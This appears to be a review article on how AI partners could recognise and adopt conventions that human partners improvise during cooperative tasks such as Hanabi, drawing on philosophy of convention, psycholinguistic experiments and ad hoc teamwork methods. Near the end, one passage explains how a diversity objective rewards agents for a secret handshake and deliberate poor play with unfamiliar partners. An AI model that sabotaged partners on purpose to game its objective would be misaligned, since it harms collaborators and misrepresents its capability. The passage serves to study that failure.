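# Should AI partners adopt the conventions a human partner invents during a task?

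## What does it mean for a partner to invent a convention mid-task?

A convention is a regularity of behaviour or meaning that works because each partner expects the other to follow it, though another regularity would have worked too. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) gives the example of greetings. Some groups shake hands and others bow, and either custom works as long as everybody present shares it. Most conventions already exist when a person learns them, but people who work together also invent new ones. Two people carrying furniture start to call an awkward wardrobe "the beast", one of them starts tapping twice to mean "put it down", and each expects the other to understand. Designers of AI systems that share tasks with people have to decide what a system should do when its human partner invents a convention mid-task.

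The card game Hanabi provides a small, exact example. Players work as a team to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, each running in order from 1 to 5. They hold their cards facing outward, so each player sees their partner's hand but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a token from a limited supply to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. If a player plays a card that does not fit on its stack, the team loses one of its three lives.

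Suppose a woman is playing Hanabi with an AI partner. The red and blue stacks stand at 1 and the green stack at 2. The AI holds, in order, a blue 4, a red 2, a red 4, a red 5 and a green 2, and only the red 2 can be played. The hint "red" would point to three cards and the hint "2" to two, so she would need both hints, and two tokens, to single out the red 2. Instead, she spends one token to point to the blue card in the first slot, meaning "play the card next to it". They never agreed on this signal. A hint like hers usually means that the card it points to is ready to play, and *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster et al., 2019) observes that even beginners hint and play this way in their first game. An AI partner that interprets her hint in the usual way will play the blue 4 and lose a life.

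The case is made up, but research papers describe similar ones. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) describes players who use a hint of an arbitrary colour to mean that the card in an arbitrary slot is playable, and notes that players must coordinate explicitly to set this up. AI agents that train together develop similar codes by themselves. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), one agent hints "blue" to get its partner to play the first card from the left. The woman's hint differs from these in that she introduces it alone, during the game, to a partner who had no part in creating it.

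Once the AI has some idea of what she is doing, it can follow her code by playing the neighbouring card now and perhaps giving her similar hints later. It can instead try to steer her back to the usual reading by playing the cards she points to and giving only ordinary hints until she drops her code. Or it can ask her what she meant. Hanabi's rules don't allow asking, since players may say nothing about a hand except through hints. Most joint work has no such rule, and asking takes a few seconds of the other person's attention.

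### Lewis's account of convention

The table below shows the problem between the two players in simple mathematical form. The first number in each cell is her payoff and the second is the AI's.

| | AI plays the hinted card | AI plays the card next to it |
|---|---|---|
| **She means the hinted card** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **She means the card next to it** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two friends who want to dine together and do not care which of two restaurants they go to. Of the four possible outcomes, the two in which they choose the same restaurant are equally good. Both are equilibria in the sense of game theory, because neither friend gains by switching restaurants alone. The friends have no conflict of interest, so their only difficulty is choosing the same restaurant.

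Let *p* be the probability the AI gives to her meaning the neighbour. If a correct play earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, playing the neighbour earns *p* on average and playing the hinted card earns 1 − *p*, so the neighbour is the better choice once *p* passes one half. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis shows that the threshold can be much higher when mistakes are more harmful. In one of his games, the first option earns 3 if the other player also chooses it and loses 26 otherwise, while the second earns 1 if the other player also chooses it and nothing otherwise. If *p* is now the probability that the other player chooses the first option, that option is worth trying only if 3*p* − 26(1 − *p*) is more than 1 − *p*, which requires *p* to be above 0.9. In Hanabi, a wrong play loses a life whichever card it was, so a partner that is unsure has good reason to play neither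 card and wait for more evidence.

Lewis built his analysis of convention on games like these, and it is still arguably the received view in philosophy. A regularity R in the behaviour of a population, in a situation that keeps recurring, is a convention if and only if the following hold and it is common knowledge in the population that they do:

1. everyone keeps to R;
2. everyone expects all the others to keep to it;
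3. everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions;
4. each person wants everybody to keep to R, provided that at least all but one do;
5. there is a rival regularity R′, which nobody could combine with R, and each person would want everybody to keep to R′ if at least all but one did.

"Common knowledge" here means that everyone knows the thing, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The last clause expresses the idea that conventions are arbitrary.

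Under Lewis's definition, a convention doesn't need a large population or a long history. His examples include two people who meet at the same place every week and two rowers who fall into a rhythm. He calls the rowers' convention peculiar because it holds between two people for a few minutes and they would find it hard to describe, but he still counts it as a convention. The woman's signal could become one too. On its first use, however, it doesn't meet the second clause. She may hope that the AI will read the hint her way, but neither of them has grounds to expect it, so the signal is still a proposal. It becomes a convention through uptake, when her partner comes to interpret the signal correctly and to use it.

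People settle a repeated coordination problem by precedent, doing again what worked last time. This complicates uptake because, as Lewis saw, a single precedent can support more than one rule. Suppose Ann telephones Bob, the line drops, and Ann rings back. The next day Bob telephones Ann and the line drops again. Ann should ring if the rule was that Ann rings back, but Bob should ring if the rule was that the original caller does. The neighbour hint has the same problem. After one successful use, with the hint on slot one and the play from slot two, the rule might be "the next slot along" or "always slot two". A later hint on slot three adds another ambiguity, because that card has a neighbour on each side. Lewis's remedy is more precedents, particularly ones that differ from one another, because fewer rules fit them all.

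Philosophers have since objected to nearly every clause of Lewis's definition. Two of the objections reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy matter for work in pairs. Margaret Gilbert rejects the demand for near-complete conformity, because a circle of friends may have a convention of sending thank-you notes even if few of them still send them. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore reject the common knowledge condition. A pair in the middle of a task will seldom strictly meet either demand, and Lewis himself thought that people rarely hold expectations about expectations beyond about the fourth level. For two partners, it seems enough to require that each expects the other to follow the convention and that an alternative would also have worked.

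### Whose convention, and could a stranger work it out?

An improvised convention is one that a partner introduces during the task and that at first holds only for that pair. Psychologists also call this a "conceptual pact" or an "ad hoc convention". A standard convention is one that a wider community already shares, so a stranger from that community could be expected to know it. Hanabi has both kinds. Players on the website hanab.live have written down a large set of signals called the H-group conventions, a stock of techniques that players learn piece by piece, mix and adapt. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, collected more than 147,000 games from people who play by these conventions. Players learn much more from such signals than the hints literally state. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, found that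 the cards human pairs play on the site fail about 26 percentage points less often than the literal content of the hints would predict.

The Stanford AI Lab makes a related distinction between skills that belong to the task and skills that belong to the partner. Dribbling helps a basketball player on any team, but each team works out in practice what a raised fist from the point guard means. In one of the lab's test games, two players copy a pattern of red and blue blocks that only the red player can see. A pair might settle on a code in which red's first block always goes horizontally opposite where the blue block belongs. A new partner who knew the rules but not the code would think the red block was misplaced.

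A newcomer may be able to work out a community's shared signal from the situation alone. Experienced Hanabi players use a move called the finesse, which Bard and colleagues explain with a four-player game. The first player tells the third, "you have a 2". The card is a red 2, which can't be played yet because the red stack is empty, but the third player has reason to think it is the white 2, which would fit, and will try to play it. The second player, whose turn comes in between, can see that this would be a mistake. Since a sensible teammate wouldn't set up that mistake, the only good explanation is that the second player holds the red 1 and should play it at once, so that the red 2 fits after all and one hint token gets two cards played. Players can reach this reading without any agreement if they assume that their teammates hint for a reason.

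The neighbour hint is much harder to work out by this sort of reasoning. Suppose the AI already knew from an earlier hint that its first card was a 4. The hint "blue" then tells it that the card is a blue 4, which cannot be played yet, so it may well conclude that she meant something else. But she might want it to keep the card, and nothing in the rules singles out the card next to it. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) makes this kind of arbitrariness precise through the symmetries of a game. Swapping the names of two colours throughout Hanabi leaves the game the same, so reasoning from the rules cannot favour a code in which red means one thing and blue another over the same code with the colours exchanged.

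Most signals lie between these poles. Even the finesse requires the second player to know which of several unseen cards to play, and the usual choice, the most recently drawn card, is partly custom. Some philosophers treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree. Cailin O'Connor, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expects that "almost everything is at least a little conventional". The degree matters a good deal for an AI partner because it can work out the part of a signal that follows from the situation by reasoning well, but it needs evidence about its particular partner to learn the rest.

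### Three test tasks

Most experiments on this subject use one of three tasks. In one of them, the reference game, a director and a matcher see the same set of pictures, usually odd shapes without an ordinary name. The director knows which picture is the target and describes it, and the matcher tries to pick it out. The two see the pictures in different arrangements, so "third from the left" doesn't help. In the repeated version, the same partners see the same pictures many times, and their descriptions get shorter as they settle on names.

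Hanabi has 50 cards. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5, so a careless discard can make it impossible to complete a stack. Players hold five cards each in games for two or three and four cards in larger games. The team starts with eight hint tokens and recovers one, up to a maximum of eight, whenever a player discards or completes a stack. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck runs out and everyone has had one more turn. Each card on a stack scores a point, for a maximum of 25. The published rules set the score to zero if the team loses its third life, but many researchers let it keep its points, so scores from different studies are not always comparable. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. It has 25 cards to play, each with a colour and a number,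 so players have to infer more from each hint than its literal content.

Overcooked is a video game about a busy kitchen. Researchers mostly use a simplified version that Micah Carroll and colleagues introduced in 2019. Two cooks move around a small grid, carrying one item at a time. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and bring it to the serving counter. The cooks score as a team for each soup they deliver before time runs out. They cannot talk, so they have to settle through their movements who fetches onions and who carries dishes. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they also have to settle whether to go clockwise or counterclockwise, since two cooks who go opposite ways block each other.

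### Playing with a copy and playing with a stranger

In self-play, an agent learns and plays with a copy of itself. In cross-play, it plays with a partner trained separately. If J(*a*, *b*) is the average score when agent *a* takes the first seat and agent *b* the second, the self-play score of *a* is J(*a*, *a*), and the cross-play score of the pair is the mean of J(*a*, *b*) and J(*b*, *a*). According to *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026), researchers treat a large gap between the self-play and cross-play averages as a sign that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions from their training.

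A high self-play score is a poor guide to how well an agent will play with a stranger, as a ten-lever game from Hu and colleagues shows. Two players each choose a lever without communicating. They score 1 point if they choose the same one of the first nine levers, and 0.9 if they both choose the tenth. An agent that trains with a copy of itself settles on one of the nine and scores a perfect 1. A stranger trained the same way has probably settled on a different one, so the two match about one time in nine and average 0.11. Both would do far better with the tenth lever, the only one that stands out, but self-play never settles on it because it scores less with a copy. The same problem occurs on a larger scale in Hanabi, where one type of agent averaged 23.97 points with itself and 2.52 with separately trained agents of its own type. One of these agents hinted a certain colour to mean "discard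 your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second".

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of cooperating well with a new partner from the first game, with no practice together. The usual tests pair agents trained by the same method. Hu and colleagues, who introduced the problem, assume that the partner's designers had the same goal and that an agent has no time to revise its strategy once play begins. Neither assumption holds when the partner is a person who invents a signal ten minutes into the task.

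Ad hoc teamwork, which Peter Stone and colleagues set as a challenge in 2010, comes closer. The challenge is to build an agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which all of them can contribute. The teammates may be people or machines of any origin, and the agent may learn about them as it goes. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) names three assumptions: the team has arranged nothing beforehand, its members share a goal, and the agent has no control over how its teammates decide what to do. The agent can influence them, but only as far as their way of deciding allows. If the woman is an adaptive partner, who can switch among several conventions, an AI that answers the neighbour hint with ordinary play may bring her back to the usual reading. If she is a fixed partner, who keeps to one convention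 whatever happens, the AI will keep losing lives.

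## How do people take up each other's improvised conventions?

People have improvised signals with human partners all their lives, so they presumably expect an AI partner to respond roughly as a human would. People pick up each other's inventions quickly. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, review repeated reference games in which a long description shrinks to one or two words within three to six repetitions. For example, "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" becomes "martini". A name like this takes several rounds to establish, but people understand some other improvised signals on first sight, even from a stranger. An AI partner would need a different ability for those.

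### From a description to a name

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, ran the best-known version of the repeated reference game. They seated two students with an opaque screen between them and gave each the same 12 cards. The cards showed tangrams, black figures made from the seven pieces of an old Chinese puzzle. Many of the figures look vaguely like people. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order, and the other, the matcher, had to put the second set in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each of the eight pairs did this six times in about 25 minutes, with a new order each time, and they misplaced only 2% of the figures.

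One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". In the second round this became "the person ice skating that has two arms", and from the fourth round on it was "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. They also took fewer turns to get a figure placed, down from 3.7 to about one.

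By the sixth round, each pair had a name for each figure that worked whichever other cards were still on the table. Directors then used only 0.4 fewer words with each position they filled, compared with 4.6 fewer in the first round. Each card placed in a round leaves fewer to choose from, so later cards could need less description. But if that explained the decline, the drop per position should have been the same in every round.

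Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also traced how a name gets accepted. The director presents a phrase, and the matcher accepts it by saying "okay" or by letting the conversation move on. A matcher who is unsure can ask for more, or add a detail and ask the director to confirm it. When one director mentioned a guy holding his book to the left, the matcher asked whether he was "kind of standing up", and the two then shared the longer description. A matcher can also reject the phrase and propose another. One director struggled to describe a figure who seemed to be carrying something like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked if this was "the guy that's pointing to the left again", and the director used that phrase in the next round.

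Both partners take up each other's terms, and the person who knows the answer may well end up using the other's. Most of this negotiation happens early. Matchers proposed a replacement phrase for 10% of placements in the first round and for none in the last. Over the same period, the simplest exchange, in which the director gives one phrase and the matcher says "okay", rose from 18% of placements to 84%. Partners did not always need to agree. One pair never came to see a figure the same way and got by with "your monk" and "my machine-gun".

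Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain how two people settle on a name for a figure by the principle of least collaborative effort. The pair tries to minimize its combined effort, not just the speaker's. Speakers often offer a phrase they know is inadequate, because a rough attempt and a quick question from the listener take less effort overall than a long search for perfect wording. The listener's replies therefore help shape the name. In the 1960s, Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer had already found that speakers shortened their descriptions over repeated references only if the listener could talk back. For the same reason, people may keep giving long instructions to an AI partner that carries them out without replying.

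In 1996, Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark introduced the term "conceptual pact" for a temporary agreement to see an object in a particular way, which two people express by using the same words for it. The words are fairly arbitrary, in that two separate conversations in one of their studies had only about a 10% chance of settling on the same term for the same ordinary object. Within a conversation, people mostly kept to one term. People also keep using a term after the reason for it has gone. A pair that has said "loafer" to tell one shoe from another tends to go on saying "loafer" when only one shoe is left and "shoe" would do.

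### When the partner changes

People do not assume that a stranger will know these names. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, had directors arrange the 12 tangrams six times with one matcher and then six times with another. In one condition, the second matcher was a newcomer who had spent the first half of the session on an unrelated task in another room. The table gives the average number of words directors used per figure.

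| Director's partner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First matcher | 40.7 | 19.1 | 13.1 | 11.0 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| Newcomer | 30.4 | 18.1 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 6.7 |

By the time the newcomer sat down, the director had a name for every figure that had already worked. This saved about ten words per figure in the first round and very little afterwards. Directors could have taken a shortcut by describing a figure once and announcing that they would call it "stair climber" from then on, but Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark searched the transcripts and found no one who did.

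If the second matcher had sat silently beside them for the first six rounds, directors went from 8.8 words per figure to 15.4, about half of what a newcomer needed, and spoke of even the first figure as something both already knew. Overhearing the talk without seeing the cards did not help at all. A person may well treat an AI that has been present from the start of a conversation like the silent matcher, and use the group's shorthand with it without explanation.

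People also expect a partner who has agreed on a term to keep using it. In *When conceptual pacts are broken* (Metzing and Brennan, 2003), people handled objects on the instructions of a speaker who was secretly working with the experimenters. After speaker and listener had settled on a term such as "the shiny cylinder", either the same speaker or a new one asked for the object again, using either that term or a different one, such as "the silver pipe". When the term stayed the same, listeners found the object equally quickly whoever spoke. When it changed, they were slower to look at the object if the original speaker was talking than if the new one was. Listeners hesitate because a familiar partner who changes the words seems to mean a different object. If people hold an AI to the same standard, an AI that switches from "the shiny cylinder" to "the silver pipe" between messages will slow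 its partner down, even though both phrases fit the object.

Psychologists disagree about how much of this depends on keeping track of individual partners. Kronmüller and Barr (2015), in *Referential precedents in spoken language comprehension*, pooled ten published experiments and found three effects, which differ in size and in how soon they appear after the listener hears the words. What speaker and listener know they share explained only a minor part of the whole. Kronmüller and Barr had earlier proposed that listeners first interpret a phrase from the words alone and consider who is speaking only if something then seems wrong. On this view, an established term is easy to understand mainly because the listener has heard it before, which fits the finding that a new speaker could use the old term without making it harder to understand.

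Conventions can also spread beyond the pair that invented them. Hawkins and colleagues discuss a 2010 experiment by Nicolas Fay and others, in which groups of eight people played a drawing game similar to Pictionary, each member playing with every other in turn. After the first few changes of partner, people went back to elaborate drawings, just as the tangram directors had gone back to long descriptions. With later partners, they increasingly opened with the simplified drawings that had worked before. The experiment had only four groups, so the evidence is weak, but the pattern makes sense, because a person who has seen the same sign succeed with several members of a group has some reason to try it on the next. Hawkins and colleagues represent this with a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which people hold beliefs about each partner and, at a higher level, about the community.

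### Reading a signal correctly the first time

The tangram pairs needed a shared history. *Instantaneous Conventions* (Misyak, Noguchi and Chater, 2016) tests what people can do without one. In its computer game, two players see the same scene from opposite sides. The scene contains three boxes, each holding either a banana, which the players want, or a scorpion, which they want to avoid. Only the sender can see inside the boxes, and only the receiver can open them. The players' only communication is the one or two white tokens that the sender may place on top of the boxes. The receiver then has either one or two axes, and opens a box by putting an axe on it.

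Shadows on the ground show how many bananas and scorpions there are, but not which box holds which. Both players can normally see the shadows, but on some trials a wall hides them from the receiver. Misyak and colleagues varied the number of tokens, the number of bananas, the number of axes and the presence of the wall, which gave 16 kinds of trial. Twenty-two students played 64 trials each, half as sender and half as receiver. The program matched them with a new anonymous partner at random every time, so no pair could build up its own code.

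The obvious use of a token is to mark a banana, and senders did this on 95% to 100% of trials with one token and one banana, depending on the scene. The interesting cases have two bananas and one scorpion.

| Scene with two bananas and one scorpion | Tokens | Axes | Wall | Trials on which the sender marked the scorpion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens | 2 | 2 | No | 2% |
| Inversion | 1 | 2 | No | 91% |
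| Wall | 1 | 2 | Yes | 48% |
| One axe | 1 | 1 | No | 32% |

With two tokens, senders marked both bananas. With one token, if the sender marked a banana, the receiver would find it but would have to guess between the other two boxes, one of which holds the scorpion. If the token means "avoid this one" instead, the receiver can open the other two boxes and collect both bananas. Both players can see the shadows and count the tokens and axes, so each can work this out and expect the other to have done so. On these inversion trials, senders marked the scorpion 91% of the time, and receivers mostly opened the unmarked boxes.

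With one axe taken away, the pair can get only one banana, and it gets one whether the token means "open this" or "avoid this", so the advantage disappears. Senders mostly went back to the usual meaning and marked the scorpion on only 32% of trials. Much as in the problem of the two diners and the two restaurants, either rule works if both players use it, and senders seem to have chosen out of habit.

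With the wall in place, the receiver does not know whether there is one banana or two. If there is only one, "avoid this one" is a poor rule, because the two unmarked boxes would hold a banana and a scorpion. A receiver who cannot see the shadows therefore does better to read a token as "open this". Senders could see that there were two bananas, but they marked the scorpion only 48% of the time, a little over half as often as without the wall.

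Most people made the switch on their first inversion trial, marking the scorpion or, in response, opening the unmarked boxes. These choices did not become significantly more common on later trials. This is difficult to explain as learning by association. A player who learned what a token means by noticing what it usually sits on would need many trials, and would be confused when the same token meant "open this" on one trial and "avoid this" on the next. Misyak and colleagues conclude that players use joint inference, settling on the most sensible meaning given what both of them know and can do. Related work on "virtual bargaining" develops this idea into a rule for choosing among conventions.

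The result does not apply to every improvised signal. In the inversion scene, a token has two natural readings and one of them earns more, but reading the woman's Hanabi hint as pointing to the neighbouring card has no such advantage. People work out signals like hers more slowly, as the tangram pairs did, through corrections, repetition and, where the task allows, questions.

### What carries over to new pictures

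When two people agree to call a figure "the ice skater", they may have only attached a label to that one figure. Or they may have come to see such figures in the same way, in which case their descriptions of similar figures should also become more alike. Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 151 pairs of people in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*. They took pictures from a collection of more than 1,000 tangrams and grouped them into sets of three that looked alike, such as three that resemble a person walking.

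The experiment had three phases. First, each person worked alone and wrote descriptions of 20 tangrams. The partners then played a reference game by text chat with ten other tangrams, one from each set of three. Five of these came up as the target in each of five blocks, and the other five came up only once, as a control. Partners swapped the roles of speaker and listener after every block. In the last phase, they described the original 20 tangrams for each other, sending one message per picture and getting no reply or feedback. They had never discussed these 20 pictures, so any new agreement about them had to come from the conversation about the other ten.

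During the game, pairs became faster and more accurate and gave shorter descriptions, improving most on the recurring tangrams. To compare the wording of descriptions, Ji and colleagues used a language model that turns texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Identical texts score 1 on this measure. The similarity between partners' descriptions of look-alike pictures they had never discussed rose by about 0.03 from the first phase to the last. People also reused more of their wording from the game for pictures that looked more like those in the game, and reuse rose steeply as the resemblance became close. How easy a picture was to name made no clear difference.

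The gain of 0.03 is small, and some of it may not come from conventions. People wrote the first descriptions before meeting their partner, and the last ones for a partner they knew, after much practice at describing tangrams. A larger gain for pictures resembling the five repeated tangrams would rule this out, but the evidence for one is mixed. The estimated difference was about 0.01 and the range of plausible values included zero, though a separate statistical comparison favoured a real difference by about 15 to 1. The control pictures had also appeared once each, which could have been enough to start an agreement and so reduce the difference. The steep effect of visual likeness is harder to explain away. On balance, partners seem to learn something broader than a list of names, though not much broader after about half an hour of play. An AI partner that stored "the ice skater" as a label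 for one picture would miss what a human partner expects it to do with the next skater-like figure.

### The limits of human uptake

People coordinate less well when they cannot see how their signals turn out. In the first banana experiment, both players watched the boxes open after every trial. Misyak and colleagues ran a second one in which 16 students placed tokens and 16 others interpreted them on a different day, and nobody learned what the opened boxes contained. Senders marked the scorpion on only 56% of inversion trials. Receivers opened both unmarked boxes on 45% of these trials, kept to the old reading on a third, and hedged on the rest, for instance by opening a single unmarked box. The two experiments differed in other respects too, so the missing feedback may not explain the whole drop. Still, about 72% of the participants used the scorpion signal at least once, so many people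 could find the better convention without help but did not rely on it.

People are also only moderately good at allowing for what their partner cannot see. When the wall was up, senders still marked the scorpion on 48% of trials, though this result is usually described as a success because they marked it much less often than they did without the wall. On those 48% of trials, the signal made good sense only to someone who knew there were two bananas, and the receiver did not. In the second experiment, the figure was 23%. An AI that assumes its human partner has fully considered both perspectives will sometimes read too much into a signal.

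Some things are hard to name. In the original tangram study by Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, the most difficult figure took an average of 26.5 words per round and the easiest took 9.7. Ji and colleagues also found that listeners made more mistakes with pictures that people tend to name differently.

Finally, people can keep using a convention after it stops being useful. *The spontaneous creation of systems of conventions* describes an experiment with a similar game of minimal signals, in which groups started with different kinds of trial. Each group developed a system of signals that suited its early trials, then kept using it in later situations for which it was poorly suited. Speakers in reference games can be more flexible. Ji and colleagues cite experiments in which pairs dropped an agreed name without discussion once the goal of the task had changed. This may be because a listener puzzled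 by a new name can ask about it, while someone looking at a token on a box can only guess.

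## How could an agent learn a partner's convention during the task?

When the AI plays the blue 4 and loses a life, it learns something about what the woman's hint meant. If it later plays the red 2 successfully, it learns a little more. Researchers have worked out in some detail four ways an agent could use this evidence. It could check which of the conventions it already knows fits her hints best, or it could have trained with so many partners that few conventions are unfamiliar to it. It could keep everything it knows about Hanabi and relearn only the part that depends on her. Or it could treat each possible meaning of her signals as a hypothesis, and hold separate beliefs about her and about players in general. The methods differ most in how they handle a convention that is new to the agent.

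### Choosing among known conventions

Most ad hoc teamwork agents that try to identify their teammates use type inference. A type is a complete rule of behaviour that assigns a probability to each action the partner might take next, given everything that has happened so far. Experts can write the list of types by hand, or a program can extract it from records of past partners. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) describes the general procedure. The agent starts with a prior probability for each type. Whenever the partner acts, the agent multiplies each type's probability by the probability that type gave to the action, then rescales the results to add up to 1. To choose its own action, the agent works out the expected payoff of each option against each type and weights those payoffs by the types' probabilities.

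Suppose the AI knows two types of Hanabi player, those who use the standard reading of a hint and those who use the neighbour reading, and gives the neighbour reading a prior of 0.05. The woman points to a card that turns out to be unplayable, while the card next to it turns out to be playable. Under the neighbour reading, a hint like this has a probability of 0.8. Under the standard reading it has a probability of only 0.1, since a player would need some other reason for it, such as wanting the AI to keep the card. The probability of the neighbour reading is now

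0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30.

A second hint of the same kind raises it to 0.77 and a third to 0.96. If a wrong play loses no more than the missed point, the AI should start to follow her code after the second hint. With a threshold of 0.9, as in Lewis's game with the heavy loss, the AI should wait for the third.

An agent can reasonably list some very unlikely conventions. Each of these hints multiplies the odds by eight, so a prior of 0.001 would delay the AI's switch by only two hints. But a prior of zero stays at zero no matter how often she uses the code. Priors can also matter in less obvious ways. Albrecht and colleagues found in simulations that priors had a significant effect on long-run payoffs.

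Albrecht and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions eventually become accurate if the partner's type is on the list with a prior above zero and the partner keeps to that type. But they point out that an agent can predict accurately without knowing which type it faces. For example, the AI could follow the woman's hints on slot one correctly and still not know whether her rule is "the next slot along" or "always slot two".

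### A convention that is not on the list

Type inference can go badly wrong when the partner's real convention is missing from the list. Suppose every hint the woman gives means "play your newest card", but the AI's list still contains only the standard and neighbour readings. If each hint has a probability of 0.04 under the neighbour reading and 0.02 under the standard one, it fits neither well but doubles the odds in favour of the neighbour reading. After ten hints, the probability of that reading has risen from 0.05 to 0.98. The AI is almost certain of a rule she has never used, because the update only compares the listed types with one another.

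Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, propose a way for an agent to test its model of a partner. The agent uses the model to generate actions the partner might have taken in each past situation. It scores these and the real actions for how well they fit the model. By generating many sequences, it learns how much the scores vary when the model is right. If the real actions score far outside that range, the agent rejects the model. It can then build another or switch to a strategy that limits its worst possible loss. In Hanabi, that might mean never playing a card based only on the partner's hints.

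This would protect the AI from false certainty, but the AI still wouldn't know what she means. The agent also takes no actions designed to expose a wrong model, so the method relies on whatever the partner happens to do. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that this can be a drawback. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) notes that an agent may decide to change a model it keeps rejecting. To do that, it needs a source of new models. Mirsky and colleagues describe one method, PLASTIC-Model, which adjusts models of earlier teammates to fit what the agent has seen of the new one.

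Another possibility is to treat types as points in a space, so that an unfamiliar user may lie close to a familiar one. Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents*, train a best response to each of a set of users. After deployment, their agent sees what a new user does but receives no reward signal. It estimates the user's position in the space and plays the response it learned for the nearest known user. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, compared with the ideal response, this loses at most

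εα*r* / (1 − γ) + *I*√(2βε) *r* / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the distance between the real user and the one the agent prepared for, *r* is the largest reward available in one step, and γ is the weight on future rewards, between 0 and 1. The constants α and β measure how sharply rewards and behaviour change between nearby users, and *I* measures how much the user's actions affect what happens next.

The guarantee is useful when similar users behave similarly, as they might if they differ in speed or caution. It is much less useful for an improvised code, because there is no halfway point between "play this card" and "play the card next to it", and someone who otherwise plays like a familiar partner can still mean something new by a hint.

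### Noticing that a partner has switched

A person who improvises a signal ten minutes into a task has changed type partway through, and ordinary type inference detects this change slowly. Suppose the AI has seen ten hints that favour the neighbour reading, and the woman then goes back to ordinary hints. Each ordinary hint is eight times as likely under the standard reading as under the neighbour reading, but the AI needs nine of them before it again considers the standard reading more likely.

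An agent can shorten this by giving older evidence less weight, so that its beliefs drift back toward their priors. If each hint counts for only 80% as much as the one after it, two ordinary hints are enough. The drawback is that two careless hints would also be enough.

The problem is worse when types are rigid. Albrecht and colleagues imagine a partner who switches at random between always choosing A and always choosing B. Once the partner has chosen both, each type has made a wrong prediction, so both have zero probability and the agent can't predict anything. Adding the probabilities each type assigns to the partner's actions, instead of multiplying them, avoids this but causes errors with partners who don't switch. If the partner always chooses A, and the list also contains a type that chooses A half the time, the probabilities settle at two thirds for the true type and one third for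 the other, when the true type's should be one.

Other agents have a separate detector for switches. Mirsky and colleagues describe one, ConvCPD, which turns the changing likelihoods of the types into a kind of image and looks for a break in it. Naik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation*, compared several detectors on two simulated robot arms that share a workspace. One arm picked up and placed an object. The other followed one of four programs (helping, racing for the object, getting in the way or barely moving) and switched to another once, at a random moment. With a detector, the arms came dangerously close an average of 1.11 times per episode after the switch, down 52% from 2.34 without one.

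Every detector caught every change within five time steps. Within three steps, or 150 milliseconds, the best caught about 86% and the worst, a form of Bayesian type inference, caught 30%. Naik and colleagues' own detector, which combines a running belief about the other arm with its latest error in predicting that arm's movement, caught 85.7%. But all the detectors reduced collisions by similar amounts, so having a detector mattered more than its speed. The hardest change to catch was from helping to racing, because both programs approach the object in much the same way.

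The detectors that learned from data had trained on these same four programs, with the moment of each change labelled, so the experiment measures how fast an agent can switch between behaviours it already knows. A jump in prediction error could also let an agent detect that its partner has started something new, but the agent would still have to work out what the new behaviour is.

### Training with many partners

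Designers can also try to prepare an agent by training it with partners that use many different conventions. In Fictitious Co-Play, which DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, designers first train a population of agents by self-play from different random starting points. They keep copies of each agent from several stages of training, so the population includes both beginners and experts. They then train a new agent to get the highest average score with the whole population. In Overcooked, people scored higher with this agent than with agents trained by self-play or agents trained with imitations of human players, and they preferred it as a partner.

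Random starting points do not guarantee different conventions. Two cooks may take different routes to the same pot and still be perfectly compatible. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore count two conventions as different only if agents that use them play badly together. Their method, CoMeDi, adds conventions to a set one at a time. The first comes from ordinary self-play. Each later convention π*ₙ* maximizes

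J(π*ₙ*, π*ₙ*) − α J(π*ₙ*, π\*) + β J*ₘ*(π*ₙ*, π\*),

where π\* is the earlier convention that works best with the new one. The first term is the self-play score, so the new convention has to be a good way to play. The next term penalizes a high cross-play score with π\*, so it also has to be different.

Those two terms alone encourage sabotage. An agent can learn to start the game with a handshake, such as leaving a plate in an odd place. It plays well if its partner responds as a copy of the agent would, and otherwise plays badly on purpose. This lowers its cross-play score even though its strategy is hardly new.

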